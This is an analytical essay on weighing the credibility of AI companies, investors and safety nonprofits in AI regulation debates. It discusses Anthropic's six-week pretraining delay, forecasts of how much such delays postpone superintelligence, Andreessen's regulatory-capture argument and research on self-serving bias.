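On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said Anthropic needed time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

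Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated how much delay this and related measures would cause. The table combines figures from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026); the latter uses the project's model. The waiting period is the time after training during which a company doesn't use its newest model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90.

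| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

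The six-week delay gains so little time because it happens once and other research continues in the meantime. The forecasters think the median of two to three days is slightly too low, but even three days is only about 7% of six weeks. The waiting period, which attracted less attention, could matter much more because it applies to each new model.

These estimates measure the safety benefit of the delay, not what it cost Anthropic. A company could lose six weeks of sales from a better model and barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The cost is what matters for judging Amodei's credibility, and nobody outside the company knows how large it was. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect serious damage, though the price could have risen for other reasons.

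Outsiders also can't tell what Anthropic would have done without the pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the computing power for the next stage of their training. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could settle this by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with what its computers did in December. Without such a check, the pause is decent evidence that Anthropic will accept some inconvenience for safety, but not that it will accept a large loss.

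An older decision may have cost Anthropic more. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the technology was safe. In hindsight the delay was expensive, because OpenAI won most of the early chatbot market. But how much the delay shows about Anthropic's motives depends on what the company expected to lose at the time, and few people predicted how popular ChatGPT would be.

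Euronews reported that OpenAI delayed Astra's release over cybersecurity concerns, and the company deserves similar credit for that. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) describes OpenAI's later promise to slow down without waiting for Congress. That promise will deserve more credit once OpenAI says which models it has held back and for how long.

### Investors who oppose regulation

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used Yandle's theory against supporters of AI regulation in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and company executives who wanted protection from competition as the bootleggers. This is a reasonable warning about the licensing Altman had proposed a few weeks earlier. But Wei and colleagues cite Andreessen and his firm among those whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-serving.

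The firm owns stakes in many AI companies and would probably profit from lighter rules, so it sacrifices nothing by opposing stricter ones. Its position hasn't changed since 2023, but neither have its interests, which makes the second test uninformative. Officials would learn much more if the firm supported a strict rule that hurt its own investments.

Officials can assess the firm's best-known argument, that compliance costs crush start-ups, without trusting the firm, because they can check which companies a law covers. SB 53, for example, reserves many of its duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The argument is weak against that law and would be much stronger against one that put the same duties on every developer. Investors could help by publishing what their small companies spend on compliance, with evidence others can check.

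### Safety nonprofits and concern about risk

Andreessen also wrote that some professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". The phrase is insulting, but the incentive is real, because a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk would struggle to raise money if donors stopped worrying about it. Its staff may be sincere, and many could earn more at an AI company, but that doesn't make their estimates of the risk accurate.

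Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. A safety group would warn about it 95% of the time if it were dangerous and 85% of the time if it weren't. A warning raises the chance only to about 32%, so it is weak evidence, like a company's endorsement of a profitable rule. But if the same group says the model is probably safe, the chance falls to about 13%. For this reason, it was informative when METR agreed in October that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low, although METR's need for access also gives it a reason to say the risk is low.

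A group can make its warnings more useful by publishing evidence that others can test. The AI Futures Project researchers want AI research paused as soon as possible, so an estimate that Anthropic's delay gained only two or three days helps their case. But they made their model available so that Gould and Bostock could run it themselves. They also said that the estimate was probably slightly low, and they welcomed the 14-day wait. Some critics want far more. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) describes a 14-day wait as so inadequate that it nearly leaves the author speechless. How dangerous the race is remains a matter of judgment, but anyone can change the model's assumptions and see how much the delay matters.

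Although the project and Anthropic disagree about a pause, both support mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Their agreement is some evidence that the proposals are sensible, but they both depend on people taking AI risk seriously. Support from Nvidia or Andreessen Horowitz would be stronger evidence.

### Strategic sacrifices and sincere bias

A company can benefit from its own sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He adds that responsible practices attract job candidates, and that rival companies copy the practices when they lose those candidates. He presents this as a way to improve the whole industry, and it may be, but it also means that Anthropic gets back some of what it gives up.

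In the worked example, a company that expects good publicity from supporting a costly rule might endorse a bad one 20% of the time instead of 5%. The ratio would then fall from 8 to 2, and the endorsement would raise the chance that the rule is good to only 46%, instead of 77%.

Even a sincere advocate may be biased, because people can come to believe what suits them. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of participants, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, the same evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to predict what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants on average when participants knew their roles before reading the evidence, but only about $7,000 more when they learned their roles afterwards. Most of the bias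 apparently came from how they read the evidence, even though they were offered a bonus for accuracy.

An AI executive with billions of dollars in shares, or a researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI, has a much larger stake than those participants had. Beliefs can also shape interests, since people who believe AI will do great good are more likely to join an AI company. A match between someone's beliefs and interests therefore doesn't show which came first.

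In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. An aide reading a company's letter will usually learn more by checking which clauses the company wants changed than by trying to judge whether its chief executive is sincere.
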